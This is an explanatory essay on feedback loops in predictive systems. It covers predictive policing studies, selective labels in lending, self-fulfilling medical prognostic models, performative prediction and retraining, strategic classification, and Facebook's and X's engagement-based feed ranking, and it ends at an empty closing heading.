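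Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the records of crimes that patrols find. After each find, the force randomly draws an area, using the same odds it used to assign the patrol, and adds the new record only if it draws the other area. Suppose area A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, area B gets 100, and officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either. The patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force keeps about 10 per cent of A's finds and 90 per cent of B's, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

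The correction adjusts the data fed into a forecasting program, so a police force can use it without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, commercial software that dozens of American police forces have used. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times for each pair of Oakland areas. The split of patrols between the two areas varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct share, still with some noise, once it was applied.

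The correction removes only the effect of where patrols go. If officers search people more readily in A than in B, the crimes they find will still overstate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if the crimes officers find and those the public reports no longer reflect the true crime rate.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without using police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

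When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The arrest records were already lopsided enough to produce this result without a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by raising the number of crimes observed by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent police, and feeding the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for other places then kept widening.

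The first result is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces a bias in its data. The second depends on the 20 per cent figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol also objects to the choice of crime, saying it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum and Isaac explain in The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race* that they chose drug crime because they could compare police records with health data. Both points are reasonable. The simulation is a strong argument against training on drug arrests, but a weaker one against software that forecasts burglary.

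### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) studied forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, and nobody told the officers which.

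Over 510 days of testing, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. But police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes when the algorithm had chosen them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third.

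This is better evidence about real policing than a simulation can provide, but it only compares the algorithm with human analysts. If the analysts' maps were biased, an equally biased algorithm would have passed. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were biased to begin with, and have no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide a feedback loop if some of those crimes were recorded only because police were there. And since officers followed an analyst's map on many of the days, the algorithm's predictions had less chance to influence its later data than they would in everyday use.

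Patrols may also create a loop that works in the opposite direction. If they prevent burglaries, residents report fewer of them, and the next forecast for that area should fall. At the average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', although the trial was too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. The urn model leaves out the effect of patrols on crime because its crime rates never change. A more recent simulation of policing in Baltimore leaves it out too, as *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) acknowledges.

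### Crimes that victims don't report

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6 per cent. If crimes found by patrols get a weight of 6 per cent, the urn formula gives area B 75.6 per cent of patrols in the 10-and-30 example, close to the correct 75. A runaway loop is therefore a minor worry for crimes like burglary, which victims usually discover, but a serious one for drug possession, where there is seldom a victim to call the police.

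Reports bring a different problem, because some people are less willing to call the police. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* cites an American survey in which 78 per cent of white respondents said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, compared with 57 per cent of Hispanic and 54 per cent of Black respondents. Suppose a mostly white neighbourhood and a mostly Black one each have 100 violent crimes, and residents report 78 in the first and 54 in the second. A force that follows the reports will send 59 per cent of its patrols to the first, when it should split them evenly. The mostly Black neighbourhood would then get too little protection, the opposite of the harm in the Oakland simulation. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, so these figures illustrate the direction of the error better than its size.

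Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) study this problem in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Ensign and colleagues' correction can't solve it because it adjusts for where police patrolled, not for who reported crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern would give a police force a reason to investigate, but it would not reveal how many crimes were missing from the records.

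The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial don't establish whether such software makes policing more biased in general, because that depends on which crimes a force forecasts and who reports them.

### Loans nobody made

A lender never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a decision selects which cases get a label. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers face it with people they didn't hire, and courts with prisoners they didn't release.

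Missing labels make some mistakes much more durable than others. Take the lender described earlier, which earns £1,000 from a good loan, loses £5,000 on a default and has a cut-off of 83 per cent. Suppose its model is wrong about two groups:

| Group | Predicted chance of repaying | True chance | Decision | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop workers | 90% | 80% | Approve | One in five defaults, so it corrects the model |
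| Freelancers | 80% | 90% | Refuse | Nothing |

The lender will soon notice that it was too optimistic about shop workers, but it could remain too pessimistic about freelancers for ever, losing an average of £400 in profit on each one it refuses. Retraining won't help, because no freelancer's repayments enter the data. An accuracy test that uses only approved loans won't help either, because it also leaves out freelancers.

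The lender can find out by approving some of the people it would normally refuse. If it lends to 100 freelancers chosen at random, about 90 should repay if they are as reliable as the table suggests, or about 80 if the model was right. The experiment would cost about £20,000 on average if the model was right and earn about £40,000 if it was wrong. But borrowers who default may suffer too, so the lender's finances alone can't justify the experiment.

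Random error sometimes gives a system data about people it would otherwise have passed over. In Pagan and colleagues' run of the model loop, the system learned quickly about the more interested group and slowly about the other, which rarely got recommendations. It eventually learned about both only because noise in the data pushed a few members of the second group over the cut-off. A lender with very precise measurements and a strict cut-off would not get data this way about the applicants it rejects.

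### When harm makes a prediction accurate

In medicine, doctors often do see the outcome for patients they decide not to treat, but the decision may have caused it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

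The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Here it is the chance that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures below are invented, with 100 patients in each group, and assume that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

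| | Before: doctors treat everyone | After: doctors treat only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 80 | 80 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 50 | 20 |
| Total alive at six months | 130 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Thirty more people have died within six months, and the model's AUC has gone up. The model predicted that people with fast-growing tumours would do worse. Without treatment they do much worse, so the two groups are now easier to tell apart.

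A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, 20 people avoid a heart attack, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that looked only at AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy policy and might drop the helpful heart policy.

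Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would show that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicted 50 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of those patients survived. The heart model would also fail this check, because it predicted 40 heart attacks and only 20 occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, either because the treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. If the hospital retrains the radiotherapy model on the new records, which reflect the harm, the model will predict 20 per cent survival and pass the check again.

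The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. In that case, anyone who knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad can tell from the direction of the change in AUC whether the new policy did harm. Real hospitals rarely fit these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, which produced harmful models with a rising AUC under ordinary treatment effects, but they used no patient data, so it is unknown how often this happens in practice.

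The conditions for this distortion exist in medicine. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a possible rule that would deny a form of life support to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10 per cent. If that life support later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital could not tell from its records, because no such patient would have received it. The lender had the same problem with freelancers, but the hospital has a recorded outcome for every patient, so it may not realise that anything is missing.

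*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from cases where doctors treated a patient despite a poor prediction. This resembles the correction for patrol finds and has a similar limit, because if doctors always follow the prediction, there are no such cases to learn from.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors get to use the model, and researchers compare how the two sets of patients fare. They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict. In the radiotherapy example, a trial with 200 patients on each side would find about 130 alive after six months where doctors worked without the model, and about 100 where they used it.

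## Where does repeated retraining settle, and is that a good place?

Once the hospital in the radiotherapy example has retrained its model on the patients it left untreated, the model has reached a stable point, where further retraining changes nothing. Yet with treatment, 30 more in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would have lived six months.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Morgenstern worried that economic forecasts would undermine themselves. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result.

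A reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, all three argued that some public forecast will be correct provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner, so that

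actual share = 0.4 + 0.3 × forecast share

A forecast of 50 per cent produces an actual share of 55 per cent, and a forecast of 60 per cent produces 58 per cent, but a forecast of 57.1 per cent produces 57.1 per cent. More generally, the actual share can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100 per cent. If the share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the two must be equal at some point.

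More than one forecast may come true if people act on it, and some may be much worse for people than others. In Merton's example of a bank, a forecast that nobody will rush to withdraw money may come true, and so may a forecast that everybody will. A forecaster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer the first.

### Stable points and optima

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas into machine learning, in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the numbers inside a model. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once people act on that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

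PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss function. A performative optimum is a θ with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a θ that has the lowest average loss on its own data, D(θ), when we hold those data fixed.

An engineer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting a new model to the data, and seeing whether the new one does better. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because the data don't show what would have happened if people had used a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges our beliefs.

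Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can restate as a school exam. Half the pupils went to well-funded primary schools (x = 1) and half to poorly funded ones (x = −1). A model predicts each pupil's chance of passing, and teachers give more attention to pupils with higher predictions. So:

- predicted chance of passing = 1/2 + θx
- actual chance of passing = 1/2 + μx + εθx

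μ is the effect of the gap in schooling, and ε is the effect of the prediction. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the model predicts 50 per cent for everyone (θ = 0), 60 per cent of the first group pass and 40 per cent of the second.

Retraining with squared loss makes the predictions match the latest pass rates, so each round replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139. It settles where θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143.

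To find the optimum, we need the performative risk, which is the same for both groups:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)²

= 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

In the first line, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² measures how unpredictable the results are, and it falls as the chance of passing moves away from one-half. The last term is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual chance. The risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

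| | Same prediction for all | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Predicted pass rates | 50% and 50% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 75% and 25% |
| Actual pass rates | 60% and 40% | 64.3% and 35.7% | 67.5% and 32.5% |
| Average loss | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.225 |

Half of all pupils pass in every column. The optimum has the lowest loss even though its predictions are wrong by 7.5 percentage points. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which widens the gap in teachers' attention and so makes the results easier to predict. A school that judged models only by their accuracy would choose it, cutting the loss by 2 per cent and widening the gap in pass rates from 28.6 to 35 points.

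Ordinary retraining would not lead the school to the optimum. Even if the school started there, retraining would lower θ from 0.25 to 0.175, then to 0.153, and eventually back to 0.143. To find the optimum, somebody would have to experiment with different models or work out how teachers respond.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which changes the data. If the school moved from the stable point to the optimum, its loss on the existing results would rise from 0.230 to 0.241. The move would also change the results, bringing the loss down to 0.225, so steering more than makes up for the worse fit. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could steer by recommending addictive content, or by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike, because their audiences are easier to predict.

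Optimising only for accuracy also causes trouble when a prediction is meant to prevent what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can give high-risk patients extra care after discharge. This extra care makes ε negative in the same equations. With μ = 0.1 and ε = −0.3, the stable point is 0.077 and the optimum is 0.0625. The optimum understates the difference in risk, so the high-risk group gets less help and 58.1 per cent of them return, compared with 57.7 per cent at the stable point. The increase is small, but the hospital gains accuracy by preventing fewer readmissions among the people most at risk.

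### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- **Limited sensitivity.** Changing θ by one unit moves the data by at most ε, where the distance between two distributions is the least average distance we would have to move records to turn one into the other.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere as θ changes, so it has a clear minimum.
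- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the exam example, each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold.

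One of their counterexamples works like a navigation service that predicts the chance of a traffic jam. If it predicts 50 per cent or more, drivers stay away and there is no jam. If it predicts less, they all come and cause one. A service that retrains each night on that day's data alone will alternate forever between predicting 0 and 100 per cent. No single prediction is stable, because the drivers' response jumps at 50 per cent.

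Jumps like this are common where people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

A single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, so Farina and Perdomo choose at random among several models instead. They prove that if a system trains a series of models, one in each of T rounds, and then picks one of them at random, the mixture is stable to within the series' regret divided by T. Regret is the amount by which the series' total loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard training methods keep regret growing more slowly than T, so this error shrinks towards zero as T grows.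 The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

The navigation service, for instance, could toss a coin each day to choose between predicting a 49 per cent and a 51 per cent chance of a jam. Jams would then occur on about half the days, and the service's average loss would be 0.260. The best single prediction for those data, 50 per cent, would have a loss of 0.250, so the mixture is very nearly stable. But drivers would get almost the same forecast every day, which makes it almost useless to them.

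### How far can a stable point be from the best model?

When predictions have little influence, stable points and optima lie close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, when the loss is γ-strongly convex, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. If ε were 0.05 in the exam example, the stable point would be 0.105 and the optimum 0.111.

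Under stronger influence, the gap can be large even if people respond in a simple way. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, consider a system that predicts a single number. Each unit added to the prediction raises the average outcome by m and its standard deviation by s. If s is zero, the stable point is also the optimum. Otherwise, its risk exceeds the optimum's by a fraction

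s² / (1 − m)²

When m and s are both 0.5, the risk at the stable point is twice the lowest possible risk. Retraining finds the right average for the current data, but it doesn't take into account that a different prediction would have made the outcomes less variable.

Kabra and Patel also show that retraining on a fixed number of new records each time never settles completely, because each round's sampling error affects the next round's data. With 100 records per round and a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.10 if predictions have no influence, but 0.23 if m is 0.9. One remedy is regularisation, here a penalty for moving far from the previous model that increases over time. A different penalty can move the stable point to the optimum, but setting its size requires a good estimate of how predictions affect the data.

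### Which signals survive retraining?

A video site that recommends popular videos makes them more popular, so an early mistake might seem likely to last. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can correct it. In Hardt's model, the average time people spend watching a video is

α × quality + β × predicted time

Quality is the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so the prediction has far more influence than the quality. Video A has a quality of 10 and video B has a quality of 5, but the site starts by predicting two minutes for A and eight for B. The first retraining changes the predictions to 2.8 and 7.7. A overtakes B at the eighth retraining, and the predictions eventually settle at 10 and 5.

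If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction prevents this if δ is greater than β − 1. With α = 0.1, β = 2 and δ = 2, the predictions settle at 1 minute and 0.5 minutes, while people watch for 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes. The predictions are in the right order but are only a third of the real watch times, so they are useful for ranking but not for forecasting. Rescaling the predictions after every round also recovers the right order, however strong the positive feedback.

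The result gives some reason to expect retraining to correct early errors in rankings, but only under favourable conditions. One such condition is that the stable signal is worth ranking by. If people click on lurid headlines wherever they appear in the ranking, retraining will favour those headlines.

The videos must also respond to predictions in a similar way. If β were 0.5 for video A and 0.9 for video B, the predictions would settle at 2 and 5, and the worse video would stay ranked above the better one. The stable signal must also reach the data regardless of the model's decisions. Residents' reports of crime do this in the policing urn, but crimes found by patrols don't, because they are recorded only where patrols go. Similarly, a lender that refuses all freelancers gets no signal about them.

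### When people respond to the rule

People often change their own records once they know how an institution makes decisions, and strategic classification is the study of this response. In the standard model, an institution publishes a rule, and people change their recorded features if they value acceptance more than the cost of the change. These choices determine the distribution map, so strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

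Some responses make people better candidates, such as when college applicants study harder to meet an admission rule. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes features that cause the outcome an institution cares about from those that are only correlated with it. For example, opening more credit cards may raise a borrower's score without making repayment more likely.

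An institution that expects gaming can raise its cut-off, but this also makes it harder for people who deserve to pass. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to those people the social burden. For a lender, it is the smallest cost that each person who would repay must bear to be accepted, averaged over all such people. The average includes those who would choose not to bear that cost.

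Suppose people can inflate their credit scores by up to 10 points, so a lender raises its cut-off from 50 to 60. In group A, three people who would repay have scores of 55, 65 and 75. In group B, three such people have scores of 45, 55 and 65. The table gives the average number of points they need to gain.

| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

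Milli and colleagues prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that when borrowers game their scores, a lender can become more accurate only by increasing the social burden. This burden is what people who would repay must spend to be approved. The gap in burden between groups also grows if the people who would repay in one group have lower scores or pay more to raise them. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers had no data on what it costs to raise a score, so the size of the burden depends on the costs they assumed.

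*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that accepting the same proportion of qualified people from each group doesn't solve this. Two groups can have equal acceptance rates while the rejected people in one are much further from the cut-off. Milli and colleagues suggest a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy.

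The standard model exaggerates how well people can game a rule. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rule, and Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who had to trade tips about Amazon's recommendation algorithm in private chat groups. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, stable points can disappear from the model as soon as some people don't respond strategically. They add that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the standard one leads to the optimum with the highest social burden. A lender that assumes applicants are perfectly informed and will game its rule may therefore set a harsher cut-off than it needs.

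### How far can a firm steer people?

Hardt and colleagues propose a measure called performative power. For each action a firm could take, compare every person's data now with what the data would be after that action, and average the differences. The firm's performative power is the largest average it could produce:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

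Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is their data after action f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. If a video app could alter daily viewing by 15 minutes per person on average by changing its recommendations, its power over viewing time would be at least 15 minutes.

A firm can gain at most its performative power, multiplied by a number that depends on the loss function, by steering people. A firm with no such power can do no better than learn from the data it has, much as a small farmer must accept the market price of wheat. In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, and treating each person differently increases it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. Few real services are that similar, so the model is better evidence that competition reduces this power than that it removes it.

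In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured part of a search engine's power with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When Google also showed adverts or shopping boxes, the reduction reached 66 per cent.

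The experiment grew out of a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Because the order was random, the differences in clicks are good evidence that position affects what people click. They set a minimum for Google's power over this group's clicks, but they don't show whether a ranking changes what people want over months or years.

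### Can anyone know the distribution map?

The main practical objection to this theory is that an institution sees data only from the models it has used, so most of the distribution map is unknown. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, but people may learn or form habits in between. Even the credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, which used real financial records, relied on an assumed response from borrowers.

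Retraining doesn't require anyone to know the map, and Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to cases where the data depend on every model used so far. But this helps only someone who wants stability, which the hospital in the radiotherapy example already has.

Engineers can sometimes estimate the strength of the feedback, β, from the retraining results. The predictions for video A went from 2 to 2.8 to 3.52, so the changes were 0.8 and 0.72. Hardt shows that the ratio of these changes, 0.9, equals β when there is no penalty. Two rounds are therefore enough to calculate the stable point. But the method fails if viewers' tastes shift between rounds, because it can't separate that shift from the effect of the predictions.

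A more general method is to record each prediction and treat it as a possible cause of the outcome. If a bank sets interest rates entirely from applicants' files, it may not be able to tell from its records whether borrowers defaulted because of their finances or because of the rate. If it varies the rates slightly at random, it can compare similar borrowers who paid different rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers used this approach to test whether an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin affected pupils' outcomes.

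A rough model of how people respond may also be good enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work showing that if the form of such a model is wrong, some error remains however much data is collected, but the error from limited data shrinks quickly as records accumulate. Searching for the best model without assuming anything about how people respond takes far more data, so the rough model can do better when data are scarce.

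These replies work best for search engines and social media, where a firm can run thousands of experiments a day and see the clicks immediately. They are weaker for loans and medical care, where outcomes take months or years to appear and an experiment may harm the people in it. In those fields the critics are largely right that the size of the feedback is unknown, so the theory is more useful for warning of what retraining might do than for calculating the best model.

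Better estimates could still be used to steer people in harmful ways. A hospital could use them to learn that withholding radiotherapy was causing deaths, but a video platform could use the same methods to find which recommendations make its viewers most predictable.

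## What happens when feeds are ranked by engagement, or by something else?

Moving a search result down one place changes what people click. It is harder to establish whether a ranking also changes what people feel and believe over weeks or months, and most large experiments on that question concern social media feeds.

### How a feed is ranked

A typical feed-ranking system works in four steps:

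1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere.
2. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking, replying or reposting.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It filters out unsuitable posts and shows the rest in order of their scores.

In symbols, where each p is a predicted probability and each w is its weight:

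score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X, formerly Twitter, gives this formula in notes on the code it released in January 2026. Its notes on a May 2026 release again describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. The company's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Social Media Today points out that he made a similar promise in 2023 and did not keep it. Even up-to-date code may not explain much. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that X released only part of the code, and that the role of the company's AI model, Grok, in ordering posts is unclear.

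The weights in a ranking algorithm set how much each kind of behaviour counts relative to the others. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* describes the weights that Twitter published in 2023. A like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets, so one expected reply counted as much as 54 expected likes. A reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. Twitter also gave a heavy weight to predicted negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* describes this as a good feature because it lets people improve their own feeds.

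Companies have long known that it matters which behaviour they rank by. In 2012 YouTube moved from favouring videos that people clicked on to favouring those they spent longer watching. Suppose 10 per cent of people shown a video with a misleading title click on it and watch for 30 seconds, while 4 per cent of people shown a second video click on it and watch for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but it averages 3 seconds of viewing each time the site displays it, compared with 12 seconds for the other.

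### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the target of its News Feed. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would prioritise posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Facebook had another motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

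Facebook used a points total as a proxy for "meaningful interaction". A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text earned 5. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

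The table compares two posts that the system expects to show to 100 people each. The response counts are invented, the point values are Facebook's, and both posts come from equally close friends.

| | Holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 20, worth 20 points | 5, worth 5 points |
| Reactions (5 points) | 4, worth 20 points | 5, worth 25 points |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 1, worth 30 points | 4, worth 120 points |
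| Total | 70 points | 150 points |

The photo gets 25 responses and the attack gets 14, but the attack ranks higher because more people comment on it. It would rank higher as long as a comment was worth more than about 3.3 points. A comment earns 30 points whether it congratulates the author or insults them.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers found that people did value posts from close friends more, but concluded that the harm from giving comments and reshares extra weight was greater than this benefit. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

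The people who write posts also responded to the new target. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The social media team of one Polish political party estimated that the change had pushed the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. But both knew what they were posting and why, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

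Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence that the formula mattered. One part of it raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment or share it again. When staff reduced this effect for posts about health and civic issues, less false content spread, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other topics, and according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the points total. Another internal document describes a plan to test the change on all posts in "at-risk countries", because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there.

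### How much should an angry face count?

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. One employee warned that this could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company reduced the angry reaction to four times the weight of a like in 2018. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that managers dropped a proposal for a larger cut at the last moment in 2019, then reduced all reactions to one and a half times the weight of a like in 2020. By September 2020, a reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

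Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions in its feed ranking to zero, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active on the site as before. The earlier weighting had therefore made the feed worse for no visible gain in activity.

In the comparison above, giving anger zero points would lower the attack's total from 150 to no less than 125, so the attack would still rank above the photo. Changing one weight may not change the order when another weight, here the 30 points for a comment, accounts for most of the score.

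Reason, an American magazine, objected that press reports had exaggerated the role of anger. The "love" reaction carried the same extra weight, and people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million). This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook singled out anger. But the weekly totals include reactions to baby photos and birthday messages, so they don't show which political posts ranked highest.

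A simple defence of ranking is that people use ranked feeds more. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that usage "immediately drops" when the company turns ranking off. The same employee thought ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. Because the feed hides posts from people we don't care about, adding them has no downside, but as the audience grows, people become less willing to share personal news with it.

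### Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

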